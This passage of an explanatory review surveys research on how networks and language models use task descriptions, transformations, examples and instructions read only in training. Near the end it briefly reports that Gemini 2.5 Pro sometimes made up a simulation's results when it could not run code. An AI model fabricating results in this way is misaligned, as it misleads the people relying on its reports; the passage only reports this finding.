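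This game and four others, including versions in which the aim was to lose or the colours changed rank, made 40 games in all. Lampinen and McClelland held the four losing versions of the poker-like game out of training, so the networks had practised losing only at the other games.

They also recruited 40 people online. After learning the rules, participants played 32 hands with feedback and 24 without. The researchers then asked them to lose another 24 hands, again without feedback so they couldn't learn the new strategy by trial and error. The analysis covers only 17 people, because 21 failed a test of the rules and two more failed a check that they had understood the instruction to lose.

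| Player | Trying to win | Trying to lose |
|---|---|---|
| People | 64% (57 to 70) | 64% (55 to 72) |
| Network with a transformation | nearly 100% | 85% (79 to 90) |
| Network with a new description alone | nearly 100% | 2% (−12 to 16) |

These figures are expected earnings as a percentage of a perfect player's. The language-only network did better here than in the grid games, since a score near zero means it bet more or less at random instead of continuing to play to win. But it still hadn't worked out how to lose.

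The network with a transformation earned more than people in both versions, but people adapted better in that their average score didn't fall. Much of their shortfall was unrelated to adapting, because they often bet the middle amount, while a perfect player bets the maximum on hands that are more likely to win than lose and nothing on the rest. People also varied a lot, and some got better or worse after the switch.

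The comparison doesn't show that people and the network adapt in the same way. The network had practised losing at four similar games, while the people had a lifetime of other experience. The exclusions also removed anyone who had misunderstood the instruction to lose, though such misunderstanding is one way adapting through language can go wrong.

When the network received 768 example bets from the held-out losing games, it earned 84% of the maximum. By this rough comparison, transforming a game it had already learned worked about as well as receiving hundreds of examples of the new one.

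### Where a new description was enough

Language alone did as well as the transformation in one set of experiments. The networks saw an image of a coloured shape and had to decide whether it fitted a concept such as "red and triangular". Lampinen and McClelland compare adapting a task through language with teaching someone that "blickets" are red triangles and then saying that "zipfs" are cyan blickets, which lets the person recognise a zipf without having seen one.

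The images combined eight shapes, eight colours and three sizes. The networks learned to recognise each feature separately, as well as many combinations of them. Some had to recognise a new combination from its description, while others transformed a familiar concept with an instruction such as "switch red to cyan". With enough training, both approaches did well.

The transformation also worked with colour and shape switches that the network had never practised. After training on 32 different switches, the network applied new ones perfectly in 40% of runs, using only their descriptions.

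Language alone probably succeeded because the new concepts were similar to ones in training. For example, a network might have learned to recognise blue triangles, as well as blue objects and circles in general, before it had to recognise blue circles. It will be mostly right if it responds to a new description much as it responds to the most similar familiar ones.

In the grid games, the same tendency causes errors because similar descriptions can specify very different tasks. The familiar description closest to "pick-up, red, blue, second" is "pick-up, red, blue, first", which differs by one word but requires the opposite behaviour. The transformation performs better because it learns from other pairs of tasks what changing that word does.

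Lampinen and McClelland also trained networks on 150 concepts chosen at random, so that some of the new concepts weren't closely related to any in training. The transformation then had a slight advantage over language alone. They suspect that whether a new task contradicts earlier ones matters more than how distant it is from them, since even the more distant concepts didn't require the network to do the opposite of what it had learned. The number of training tasks may matter too, because the networks learned roughly 100 to 300 visual concepts but only 18 grid tasks.

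### Choosing the change by examples or by words

Words can specify a transformation as well as a task. Saying "try to lose" is much quicker than showing someone several games played both to win and to lose. Lampinen and McClelland (2019) compared verbal instructions and examples as cues more directly in *Zero-shot task adaptation by homoiconic meta-mapping*, an earlier version of this work. The network built its task representations from examples in both cases, and only the cue for the transformation differed.

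With card games, words and examples worked about equally well as cues. With polynomials, examples worked slightly better, especially for transformations that the network hadn't practised. When the network applied these transformations to new polynomials, its average squared error was 1.78 with examples and 2.35 with words, compared with almost 9 for an untrained network.

The researchers suggest that examples describe the change more richly than words do, but part of the gap may have a simpler cause. The unfamiliar transformations included adding 2 and multiplying by 2, while the trained ones used only 1, 3 and their negatives. A network that starts with no knowledge of numbers probably could not have learned what the word "2" meant, whereas the example pairs showed its effect. This does not apply to other cases, such as a new rearrangement of the four variables, where only the order of the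 words was new.

In the card-sorting game from the first section, it was unclear whether a learner taught with examples or one taught in words would adapt better if the teacher swapped the piles. The grid games included almost exactly that change, and the networks adapted about equally well whether they had learned the original task from examples or from words. Practice at making this kind of change mattered far more. The intervals are wide, however, so there could still be a moderate difference, and Lampinen and McClelland didn't test whether one kind of representation is easier to adapt without such practice.

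A transformation can also help when it doesn't produce perfect performance immediately. In the experiments with polynomials, the researchers gave the network examples of a new task but let it adjust only z, leaving all its weights fixed so that it couldn't forget the old tasks. Starting from the transformed representation, its total error while learning was about an eighth of the error from the next best starting point, which was the average of all the tasks it knew. (A good starting point might also have helped Riveland and Pouget's network, whose similar search often got stuck.)

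### A language of fourteen words

In the grid games, the language-only network began with no knowledge of language and learned 14 words from 18 task descriptions. These words were the names of two games, ten colours, "first" and "second". It had encountered "second" in only eight tasks, and never with red and blue. The experiment therefore shows that a network may fail to use a word systematically after so little practice. It is much weaker evidence about what a learner can do with a language it already knows, so it doesn't establish that language is a poor way to specify a new task.

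The learned transformation was also specified in words. An instruction like "switch colors" is closer to how people usually give instructions than a full description of the new task is. Someone who already plays poker needs to hear only what has changed, so the instruction can be short. The experiments therefore compare two ways of using language, and the more successful one let the network reuse what it had learned about the old task.

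Pretraining changes the comparison because a language model has seen words like "second", "lose" and "opposite" in a huge number of sentences before it encounters the task. Riveland and Pouget's best network read its instructions through such a model, which helped it perform new tasks without a separate transformation step, although the network had also practised more than twice as many tasks as the grid-game agents. People now routinely give language models new tasks by describing them.

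More varied training can also help. *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023) describes a transformer trained on a constantly changing series of tasks, each with new instructions and a few worked examples. This training was meant to teach it to use new words systematically, which it couldn't learn by memorising one fixed set of tasks. The method is closer to meta-mapping than to using a description alone, since the network still receives examples, but the result suggests that the grid games' lack of variety was a large part of the problem.

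The transformation had its own drawback, because someone had to identify which tasks were reversed versions of each other and train the network on those pairs. Lampinen and McClelland hoped that later systems would find such relationships on their own. They also expected that having the network produce explanations would help, which Lampinen and other colleagues tested in *Tell me why!* the following year.

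Pretraining doesn't guarantee that a network will follow an instruction that contradicts what it learned to do in training. When a new task required choosing the weaker stimulus, Riveland and Pouget's network with GPT-2 XL seems to have mostly chosen the stronger one, much as the grid-game agents kept collecting red objects.

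## Instructions placed in the training data instead of the prompt

The networks in the last two sections received each instruction at the moment they had to carry it out. Language models also come across huge numbers of instructions during training, in manuals, textbooks and source code, often without any example of someone following them. Cook, Sapora and colleagues (2025), in *Programming by Backprop*, tested whether a model that has only read a procedure in this way can later perform it. ("Backprop" is short for backpropagation, the calculation that determines how training shifts each weight.)

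### Reciting a function and running it

One of their invented functions is called Blaankle. It adds a number to itself and then drops any minus sign, so the Blaankle of −7 is 14. A model can learn to write out the function's code or to work out its results, and each skill has its own loss:

L(instruction) = − Σⱼ log p(cⱼ | name, c₁, …, cⱼ₋₁)

L(execution) = − Σⱼ log p(aⱼ | name, input, a₁, …, aⱼ₋₁)

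Here c₁, c₂, … are the tokens of the code, and a₁, a₂, … are the tokens of the answer, including any working. A model can bring the first loss close to zero by memorising the code as a string of symbols, without learning that the code turns −7 into 14.

Cook and colleagues therefore also trained the model on other functions, for which it saw both the code and worked questions. They hoped it would learn how code relates to results in general and apply this to functions for which it had seen only the code. Suppose one of the functions with worked questions, florp, subtracts 4 from a number and doubles the result.

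In the *proactive* order, the model first learns florp's code together with questions such as "What is the florp of 10?" and the answer, 12. Then it learns the code for Blaankle, with no questions. In the *retroactive* order, it first learns to write the code for both functions, and then practises questions about florp alone. The test in both cases is to give the Blaankle of −7 with no code in the prompt.

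### Arithmetic, ciphers and grammars

The researchers generated 1,000 arithmetic functions, some with loops and conditions. In the main experiment, Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion weights learned 100 functions with questions and another 100 from code alone.

In the proactive order, larger models did better on the functions they had only read, and shorter functions were easier. The two larger models could sometimes answer without writing out the steps, which the smallest could hardly do. Writing out the steps made them more reliable, especially on longer functions. The number of practice functions also mattered. The 8-billion-parameter model did about as well after practising 100 functions as the 1-billion-parameter model did after 800.

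The retroactive order worked well only when the second stage used reinforcement learning. With ordinary fine-tuning on worked solutions, the 8-billion model ended up below the 1-billion model trained with reinforcement learning. A method that learns from both good and bad solutions, but not from fresh attempts by the model, came in between. Cook and colleagues conclude that it helps the model to see wrong solutions and to practise on its own attempts. (They ran each experiment only once, so small differences between methods mean little.)

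They also used 702 exercises from the programming website Leetcode. The first proactive stage alone improved results on programs that the model hadn't practised, and reading the code of those programs in the second stage improved results further. The pretraining data probably included all of these programs, so the exercises are a weaker test than the invented functions.

The cipher experiment tested whether the skill carries over to a different kind of procedure. OpenAI's GPT-4o was trained on Leetcode programs and then on the code for three invented ciphers. In one of them, each letter moves along the alphabet by a fixed shift plus its position in the text. With a shift of 3 and positions counted from zero, "cab" becomes "feg". GPT-4o couldn't use these ciphers at all before training, but could encrypt text with reasonable accuracy afterwards.

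Another copy of GPT-4o learned the ciphers from worked examples. Most online examples of shift ciphers move each letter by 13 places, so the researchers drew the shifts from a bell curve centred on 13, with nearly all between 9 and 17. The copy trained on examples did better at its best shifts, but its accuracy varied much more from one shift to another. The code treats every shift alike, so a model that learns from it should be less likely to favour the common ones. The card game in the first section didn't show this advantage of instructions over examples, because its random cards were equally likely to include each picture.

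A later version of the work added artificial grammars, which are sets of rules for building strings. For example, one rule might allow "ab", and another might allow adding an "a" before and a "b" after any valid string, which gives "aabb" and "aaabbb". The models read a grammar's rules and then had to generate strings that obeyed them. They had some success, so the effect isn't limited to computer programs.

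Combining procedures was harder. A composite function might apply Blaankle and then florp, which turns −7 into 14 and then into 20. The model had learned the code for each part separately, and the composite's code referred to them only by name. The Llama models could sometimes evaluate composites by writing out the steps but failed when they had to answer directly. GPT-4o had some success even when answering directly, though outsiders can't check whether OpenAI's system performs extra computation before it replies.

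### What one instruction is worth

The 2026 version of *Programming by Backprop* reports that a single instruction can replace up to 100 examples of the procedure in training. This figure compares the instruction with the examples and doesn't measure how well the models learned the procedure from either. Cook and colleagues describe the models as only "noisily" programmed.

The figure also leaves out the examples needed to teach the model to use instructions. In the main Llama experiment, the first proactive stage contained 90 questions for each of 100 functions, or 9,000 in all. If every later instruction saved 100 examples, it would take instructions for 90 new functions to make up for those 9,000. The initial training could still be worthwhile, because the cipher experiment suggests that a model can reuse the skill on quite different procedures.

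The phrase "a single instruction" is also slightly misleading, because the Llama models trained on each function's code 30 times, with a differently worded request and introduction each time. The code never changed, but the method worked much less well without the varied wording.

When Cook and colleagues mixed all the training data together instead of training in two stages, the model needed to see each piece of code more often to reach similar accuracy. They suggest that the model learns little from reading code until it has learned how code relates to results.

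### Code works better than prose

The researchers also described the same functions in ordinary English. They described Blaankle, for example, as a process that doubles its input and returns the absolute value. Every description was complete and correct, but the 8-billion-parameter Llama model learned far more from code.

Code may be easier to learn from because it is explicit and always has the same structure. But Llama's developers deliberately trained it on a lot of code, so the result may reflect that training more than any general weakness of English. Larger models did better with the English descriptions, which suggests that the gap may shrink. The success with grammars suggests that formal structure matters, not just resemblance to the programs in pretraining.

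Either way, the figure of 100 examples may not apply to ordinary written instructions. The documents used to teach models their values are also written in prose, and Cook and colleagues ask whether such principles would work better in symbolic form.

### Knowing a definition without using it

Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025), in *Latent learning*, give a more general account of why reading isn't enough. The term comes from experiments with rats. A rat that is neither hungry nor thirsty will walk past food in a maze, but if it is hungry on a later visit, it will go straight to it. It learned where the food was before it had any use for that information. Lampinen and colleagues argue that neural networks mostly fail to do this, because training changes their weights only in ways that help with the current task.

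The researchers tested this with 4,096 invented codebooks, each mapping 40 symbols to other symbols. They trained a transformer from scratch on the codebooks' definitions and on examples of messages encoded with them. For some codebooks, they left certain symbols out of all the example messages but kept them in the definitions.

The model could recite the definitions from memory, and it could encode the missing symbols when the definition was in the prompt. But when it had to combine the two, encoding the symbols without the definition in the prompt, it scored close to zero.

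Putting the relevant document back into the prompt solved the problem. The researchers used a perfect search system that always included the right document, along with some irrelevant ones, so the experiment doesn't show how well a real search would work. The model also had to be trained to use information from earlier in the same document. Without that training, it scored only about 6% on the missing symbols, even with the definition in the prompt.

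The near-zero score seems to conflict with the finding that Llama and GPT-4o could run functions they had only read. Lampinen and colleagues point out that performance in such studies is usually low in absolute terms. They also suspect that the variety of the training data affects the result. Llama had been trained on a great deal of code before the experiment, whereas their own model had been trained only on codebooks.

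Writing out the steps probably helps too. A model that first writes down what Blaankle does puts the instruction back into its context, where the model can use it more flexibly. This can't be the whole explanation, since the larger models could sometimes answer without writing out any steps.

*Programming by Backprop* reports that models follow instructions less reliably when the instructions appeared only in training than when they are in the prompt. When the code is in the prompt, the model only has to apply it. Otherwise, it first has to recall the exact code from its name. For a composite function, it has to recall three definitions. If it recalled each one correctly 90% of the time, independently of the others, it would get all three right only 73% of the time, and it could still make mistakes in the calculation.

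Developers still have a reason to put instructions in the weights rather than the prompt, because a long prompt takes up space every time someone uses the model. *Analyzing and Internalizing Complex Policy Documents for LLM Agents* (2025) describes training an agent to respond to a policy's identifying number as it would to the full document. The number plays the same role as the name "Blaankle".

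### The same facts in the prompt and in the weights

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) compared prompting and fine-tuning more directly in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*. They gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash the same invented facts either in the prompt or through fine-tuning, and tested what it could infer from them.

One test used fictional celebrities. A training sentence might name Daphne Barrington and then describe her as the director of a certain film. The test gave the description first and compared the probabilities the model assigned to four possible names. With the whole dataset in the prompt, the model was almost always right. After fine-tuning, its accuracy was close to zero. Researchers call this failure to use a fact in the opposite direction the *reversal curse*. Accuracy was well below the 25% expected from guessing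 because the training data gave other celebrities' descriptions before their names. This trained the model to produce those names, so it assigned them higher probabilities whatever the description was.

The prompt also gave better results when the model had to combine two facts, such as "all glon are yomp" and "all troff are glon", into a third. The advantage was smaller when the facts belonged to a larger system of animals and objects, with invented words in place of the real ones. In that case, fine-tuning alone produced some correct reversals, perhaps because related facts gave the model another way to reach the answer. When the training data contained only one fact about a category, both methods did poorly.

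To improve fine-tuning, the researchers had a language model draw inferences from the training data in its prompt, then added these inferences to the training set. In some requests, they asked the model to rephrase and reverse a single sentence. In others, they gave it all the documents and asked what followed from one of them given the rest. Fine-tuning on the larger set matched putting the data in the prompt on the celebrity test and often beat it on the others.

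The added sentences state only what was already implied about the invented world, so that the weights can learn it in the form needed to answer a later question. Like the method in the first section that turned a specification into input–output pairs, this method uses extra computation to turn words into training data closer to the intended use.

The drawback is that someone has to guess in advance which inferences will be useful. Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026), in *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, trained the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash on two sets of invented facts but added inferences for only one. The added inferences gave no measurable improvement on the other set.

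Training the model to reason about what it remembered worked better. The researchers first showed it a few examples of useful reasoning, then used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers about the first set. The model also became much better at answering questions about the second set, although it had only read those facts. On questions that required combining several facts, it sometimes did almost as well as when everything was in the prompt.

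Pure reversals remained difficult, and the model's accuracy stayed well below what it achieved with the facts in the prompt. To find a name from a description, the model learned to recall one celebrity after another and check whether each one's description matched. This uses every fact in the direction the model learned it, but fails if the model never recalls the right name or recalls a description incorrectly.

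*Can Language Models Learn While They Think?* (2026) reports that training newer models on facts taught them the format of the facts and damaged their reasoning. Training them instead on behaviour that reflected a conclusion worked as well as putting the conclusion in the prompt, and left their reasoning intact.

### When fine-tuning does better

These results mostly concern facts that a model has to use in a new way. A prompt has less of an advantage when the task is to learn a pattern from examples.

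Lampinen and colleagues included a small test of this in their 2025 comparison. They invented a mathematical procedure that, among other things, turns 2ˣ into x², and taught it to Gemini with examples, either in the prompt or through fine-tuning. The prompt worked better when there were few examples, but fine-tuning improved as the number grew. With eight training examples, fine-tuning worked better if a sentence identifying the type of expression came before each answer. Putting the sentence after the answer didn't help, so when it came first it probably served as a reasoning step at test time.

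*Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Das and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger comparison, using artificial languages and 18 open models with 0.5 to 13 billion weights. The models received strings that followed a grammar, with no instructions and no statement of the rules. Each model was scored on the probability that a randomly chosen new valid string had a lower loss than a randomly chosen string with a single error, so a score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

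This test avoids a problem with comparing the losses directly. A fine-tuned model and a prompted one start from different weights and prompts, so one may assign every string a higher probability without having learned the grammar any better. Ghosh and colleagues argue that earlier studies reached conflicting conclusions partly because they lacked a comparable measure. Some also gave the two methods different numbers of examples, or stopped fine-tuning after one pass through the data.

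With enough examples, such as 512, fine-tuning brought every model above 0.99. Learning from the prompt was much less consistent. With up to 32 examples, the average score ranged from 0.59 for Llama 3 to 0.78 for the Qwen family. The score also depended on which symbols the language used, and was lowest with tokens the model had rarely seen in pretraining, even though the grammar was the same.

Fine-tuning usually did better than learning from the prompt on new strings from the same language. But when the researchers changed between one and five rules of the grammar, the two methods performed about equally, and both did well only when a single rule had changed. So this experiment doesn't support a general claim that learning from the prompt is more flexible.

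It doesn't contradict the results with invented facts either, because the models never had to apply a stated rule. They were also fairly small and hadn't been trained to follow instructions. Size may matter, since in the Gemini study a smaller version of the model learned some kinds of inference better from fine-tuning than from the prompt.

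## How many demonstrations a task description is worth

Cook and colleagues found that one instruction in the training data could replace up to 100 examples. The number of demonstrations that a description in a prompt can replace varies much more. Nguyen, Jiang and Kong (2026), in *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?*, calculate that a very precise description can be worth 106 demonstrations, but fewer than five if there is a one-in-ten chance that it describes the wrong task.

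They treat a description as a prior, meaning information about which tasks are likely before the learner sees any demonstrations. Descriptions differ in specificity and reliability. *Specificity* is how much a description narrows down the task. "Write this report as an accountant" leaves most of the task open, while a step-by-step workflow leaves very little. *Reliability* is the probability that the description is about the right task. An instruction may be out of date or meant for a different job. In the card game from the first section, "things in the night sky go left" wasn't specific enough. A teacher who sometimes says "star" when the rule is "moon" isn't reliable.

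To put descriptions and demonstrations on one scale, Nguyen and colleagues adapt a measure from statistics called *effective sample size* (ESS). It is the number of extra demonstrations that would reduce the learner's error as much as the description does:

error(description and n demonstrations) = error(n + ESS demonstrations)

If a learner does as well with a description and 5 demonstrations as with 15 demonstrations alone, the description is worth 10 demonstrations. Researchers can work this out from the learner's errors alone, so they can apply the measure to a language model without knowing what it has learned from its training data. But the measure covers only the task at hand. Two prompts that lead to the same error can still put the network in different internal states, or prepare it differently for a change in the task.

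### Where 106 comes from

Nobody can directly measure how specific or reliable an ordinary sentence is, so Nguyen and colleagues started with a task in which they could set both. In *linear regression*, the task is a list of d hidden numbers, w₁ to w_d. An input is a list of d random numbers, and the output is

y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + noise

where the noise has a variance of 1. A demonstration is one input with its output. The learner has to predict the output for a new input, and its error is the average squared distance from the output without noise.

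A description estimates each hidden number, typically with an error of about τ. Its specificity is the precision c = 1/τ², so a typical error of 0.1 gives a precision of 100.

The value of a reliable description follows from comparing two errors:

1. With only the description, each of the d hidden numbers contributes τ² to the error, which adds up to dτ² = d/c.
2. With only t demonstrations, a learner that starts out knowing almost nothing has an error of d/(t − d − 1), provided t is greater than d + 1. If every demonstration were equally informative about all the hidden numbers, the error would be d/t. But random inputs leave some combinations of the numbers less certain than others, and making up for this takes d + 1 more demonstrations.
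3. The errors are equal when c = t − d − 1, which means t = c + d + 1.

With five hidden numbers and a precision of 100, the description leaves an error of 0.05, and it takes 100 + 5 + 1 = 106 demonstrations to get the error that low.

The formula is less accurate for vague descriptions. In the numerical examples, the hidden numbers have mean zero and variance 10, so the learner knows something about them at the start. A description with a precision of 1 is then worth 5.9 demonstrations, whereas the formula gives 7. For the precise description, the exact figure is 105.9.

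### One chance in ten of being wrong

Suppose now that one description in ten is about some other task and contains no information about this one. If p is the reliability, the lowest error a learner can achieve without demonstrations is

[10(1 − p²) + p²/c] · d

For p = 0.9, c = 100 and d = 5, this is about 9.5 instead of 0.05. The description is worth only 4.7 demonstrations, because a learner with no description would do as well with that many. Making the description more precise hardly helps, because the precision c appears only in the second term. Raising c from 1 to 100 makes a reliable description about eighteen times as valuable, but increases the value of the unreliable one only from 4.1 to 4.7.

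A description that is right nine times out of ten is worth this little because the measure averages squared errors, which gives large mistakes a lot of weight. About 95% of the remaining error comes from the one description in ten that is wrong. Someone who only wanted predictions to be nearly right most of the time would value the same description much more.

The loss also depends on the size of the task. With 50 hidden numbers, the same chance of being wrong reduces the description's value from 151 demonstrations to 41.

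Demonstrations can restore most of what was lost because they show whether the description applies. The learner can trust the description's estimates if they predict the demonstrated outputs well, and ignore them otherwise. The recovery starts slowly. The description is worth only 4.6 extra demonstrations after the learner has seen three, but 18.5 after eight and 83.5 after 100.

A reliable but very vague description can also be worth 4.7 demonstrations at first. After 100 demonstrations it is worth less than one, because the demonstrations have supplied all the information in it. The two descriptions are equally useful at the start, but only the precise one is worth checking against demonstrations. Nguyen and colleagues therefore suggest adding demonstrations to an instruction that might be wrong.

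### Describing part of a task

Many descriptions cover only part of a task. Suppose a reliable description gives precise estimates of three of the five hidden numbers and leaves out the other two. The missing numbers each add 10 to the error, for a total of about 20. Three demonstrations without a description leave about the same uncertainty, so the description is worth roughly three demonstrations, however precise its three estimates are.

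Demonstrations make this description more valuable too, by filling in what it left out. The next table compares the four kinds of description for tasks with five hidden numbers.

| Description | Worth with no demonstrations | Worth after 100 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Precise and reliable | 106 | 103 |
| Precise, with a 10% chance of being wrong | 4.7 | 83.5 |
| Very vague but reliable | 4.7 | 0.45 |
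| Precise and reliable, for three of the five numbers | 3.2 | 44.0 |

A description of four of the five numbers would be worth only 4.6 demonstrations at first, so adding the last number makes the description worth more than twenty times as much. This is again because of how the error adds up, since one unknown number is enough to make most predictions poor.

The model treats each description as either entirely relevant or entirely irrelevant to the task. This is a serious simplification, because real instructions can be right about some parts of a task and wrong about others.

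### Networks that learn how far to trust descriptions

The figures so far are for an ideal predictor, one that combines all its information according to the laws of probability. Nguyen and colleagues trained small transformers on the regression tasks to see how close a network could come to this ideal. The prompts contained the description's estimates but not its precision or reliability, so each network had to learn those from its training data.

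When the training and test descriptions were equally reliable, the networks nearly matched the ideal predictor. The largest gap was for reliable descriptions with a precision of 10, which were worth 14.3 demonstrations to the networks and 16.1 to the ideal predictor.

When the reliability of the descriptions changed between training and testing, the networks still relied on them as much as they had learned to in training. Networks trained with 10% irrelevant descriptions gave each estimate about 88% of its full weight even when every test description was right, and so got only 60% of the possible value from the descriptions.

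When 10% of the test descriptions were wrong, networks trained only on correct descriptions did almost as well as possible with no demonstrations. But with six or more demonstrations, they did worse with a description than without one, because they kept relying on it even when the demonstrations contradicted it. Networks trained with just 1% of descriptions wrong didn't have this problem.

### Language models with and without reasoning

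Nobody trains language models on these regression tasks, so Nguyen and colleagues wrote the precision into the prompt. They also used a simpler task, in which the model is given a few numbers drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 60 and has to predict the next one. The best prediction is the curve's mean, which isn't in the prompt. The prompt can also include a description of the second bell curve from which this mean was drawn, for example one centred on 510 with a standard deviation of 30.

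Here the precision c is measured in demonstrations, so it is 60²/30² = 4. If m is the mean in the description and ȳ is the average of the n numbers shown, the ideal prediction is

(c · m + n · ȳ) / (c + n)

Suppose the numbers are 548 and 431, which average 489.5. The ideal prediction is then about 503. If the description gave a standard deviation of 10 instead of 30, c would be 36 and the ideal prediction would be about 509.

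The researchers gave six models the same 200 tasks. They tested five both with and without written reasoning before the answer, but couldn't turn reasoning off for the sixth, Claude Haiku 5.5. The next table shows results for the most precise descriptions (c = 36). Each description's value, measured in demonstrations, is a median over prompts with one, two and four numbers. The errors are typical distances from the true mean when the prompt contained one number.

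| Model | Worth, no reasoning | Worth, with reasoning | Error, no reasoning | Error, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal predictor | 34.6 | 34.6 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 10 | 35 | 15.2 | 9.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5.8 | 35 | 13.6 | 9.5 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 2.0 | 35 | 32.6 | 9.5 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 5.5 | undefined | 28.5 | 9.6 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 2.7 | undefined | 31.5 | 11.9 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | – | 28 | – | 27.0 |

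Without reasoning, none of the five models got even a third of the possible value from the description. With reasoning, four of the six had almost the same error as the ideal predictor. (The undefined values are for models that did better with the description than they ever did from numbers alone, because they made mistakes when averaging long lists.)

Without reasoning, all five models would have done better to ignore the number they were shown and repeat the mean in the description, which would have given an error of about 10. Seeing more numbers sometimes increased the error. Opus 4.6's error rose from 13.6 with one number to 18.9 with two, because it gave the numbers too much weight.

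By the same reasoning, an error near 9.5 is not strong evidence of careful calculation, since a model could get close to it by copying the description. Two other results are more convincing. The first uses less precise descriptions, with a standard deviation of 30, where copying gives an error of about 30. With four numbers in the prompt, the four best models had errors between 19.8 and 20.1, compared with 19.9 for the ideal predictor.

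The other is a control in which the researchers kept the accurate descriptions but stated their standard deviation in the prompt as 30 instead of 10. A model that judged the descriptions only by how accurate they usually were would have relied on them as much as before. For an ideal predictor that believed the prompt, the descriptions' value fell from 34.6 demonstrations to 13.7. For Opus 4.6, GPT-6 Sol and Gemma 4 31B with reasoning, it fell to between 11 and 14, so these models were using the stated standard deviation.

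Even with reasoning, gpt-oss-20b made arithmetic mistakes, sometimes swapping the weights of the description and the numbers. Haiku 5.5 skipped its reasoning in 28% of its replies to prompts with a single number, but with two numbers its error was as low as the ideal predictor's.

For most open models, the two runs differed in more than reasoning, for instance in the software that ran the model. The two Opus 4.6 runs had the same settings except for reasoning, and they show the same pattern.

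*Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) had earlier found a similar weakness in small open models, which were told in a sentence how often a coin landed on heads. The sentence had little effect on models that hadn't been trained to follow instructions, and they kept giving heads a probability of roughly 60% to 80%. Three example flips improved their predictions considerably, though even 100 flips didn't make them exact. These models answered without reasoning, so their preference for examples over descriptions may reflect how they answered more than what language models can do with words.

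Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) found in *From Prompts to Posteriors* that reasoning made a similar difference in a task that resembles scientific research. The models had to identify an invented protein from the results of up to six experiments. The prompt gave the initial probabilities of eight protein classes and all the formulas needed to update them. Without reasoning, the models' final probability for the correct class was, on average, over 30 percentage points lower than that of an ideal program that chose its own experiments. With reasoning, recent models came close to the exact answer.

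In a harder version, no formula gave the answer, so the model needed to run a simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised this, but when it couldn't run code, it sometimes made up the simulation's results. Once it could run Python, it matched the ideal program. This suggests that models without reasoning often fail because they lack computation, not because they misunderstand the description.

### When the prompt admits it may be wrong

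Nguyen and colleagues also tested whether language models could work out when to distrust a description. They added a one-sentence warning that the description had a 10% chance of being wrong, in which case the mean could be any whole number from 100 to 999. The warning was accurate because the researchers weighted the results as if one in ten descriptions were irrelevant.

Even one number can be strong evidence here. Suppose the description gives a mean of 510 and a standard deviation of 10. A first number of 540 raises the probability that the description is right from 90% to about 98%, while a first number of 800 lowers it to below 0.1%.

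The warning reduced the description's value to the ideal predictor from 34.6 demonstrations to 5.0. Almost all of the remaining value comes from checking the description against the numbers, because it is worth only 0.3 demonstrations to a predictor that trusts it 90% regardless of the numbers. Only three models were tested. With reasoning, the description was worth 5.0 demonstrations to Opus 4.6, 4.8 to GPT-6 Sol and 3.2 to Haiku 5.5. Without reasoning, it was worth about 1 to Opus 4.6 and GPT-6 Sol.

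The models needed a complete warning to weigh the description against the numbers. In another version, the prompt gave a 50% chance that the description was wrong but said only that the mean would then be "unknown". The ideal prediction then depends on what one assumes about the unknown mean, but some numbers should still count against the description. GPT-6 Sol, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5 9B mostly gave the description a weight of one half, whatever the numbers were. When the prompt specified the range of possible means, the share of GPT-6 Sol's replies that nearly matched the ideal prediction rose from 10% to 90%.

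### From numbers to ordinary words

The main limitation of these tests is that the tasks are numerical and the prompts include the precision. People who write instructions rarely add a standard deviation or the chance that the instruction is out of date, so a model that can use these figures when they are given may not be able to infer them when they are missing.

Small changes in wording were enough to make Haiku 5.5's replies worse. When it read that the mean was "about" some value, "give or take" some amount, 71% of its replies with reasoning repeated that value and ignored the demonstrations. The phrase doesn't specify a bell curve, so no single calculation was correct, but ignoring the demonstrations was rarely the best response. When the sentence described the value as an earlier estimate with a standard error, 99% of the replies with reasoning were nearly ideal.

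Another experiment resembles the card game but uses descriptions closer to ordinary instructions. Each message has six properties, such as whether it requests a payment or concerns travel. A hidden rule selects two of them and specifies whether each must be present or absent. Messages that meet both requirements go into folder A, and the rest go into folder B. There are 60 possible rules. A broad note names one of the two properties, leaving 20 rules. A specific note might say that a message must request a payment to go into A, and that the other property is whether it concerns travel. This leaves two rules.

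| Note | Messages already sorted | Ideal predictor | Haiku 5.5 | GPT-6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | none |
| Broad | 2 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Specific | 0 | 3.7 | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| Specific | 2 | 11.4 | 9.9 | 9.5 |
| Specific, 50% chance of being wrong | 2 | 3.0 | 2.6 | 3.2 |

The last three columns show how many extra sorted messages each note was worth when both models reasoned. The broad note by itself is worth no extra messages, because any given message still has a one-in-four chance of going into A. The specific note is worth more once the learner has seen some sorted messages, because any sorted message that requests a payment shows which of the two remaining rules is right, while a learner without the note still has many rules to rule out.

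The two models came close to the ideal values in these conditions, so they can do more than average numbers. But they had the exact list of possible rules and the exact chance that the note was wrong, so the experiment doesn't show how well they would judge a vague request from a colleague.

The measure can mislead, because a high value can mean either that a learner is good at using descriptions or that it is bad at using demonstrations. With two sorted messages already given, the specific note was worth another 13.5 messages to GPT-6 Sol without reasoning, compared with 11.4 for the ideal predictor. The model's value was higher even though it made much larger errors, because it learned so slowly from sorted messages that it would have needed many more of them to match the note.

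### Some demonstrations are worth more than others

Demonstrations also vary in how informative they are. Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, describe a prompt that pairs Japan with Tokyo and France with Paris and leaves the USA unpaired. The rule could be "capital" or "largest city", so the answer could be Washington or New York. Adding Australia with Sydney and Turkey with Istanbul would rule out "capital".

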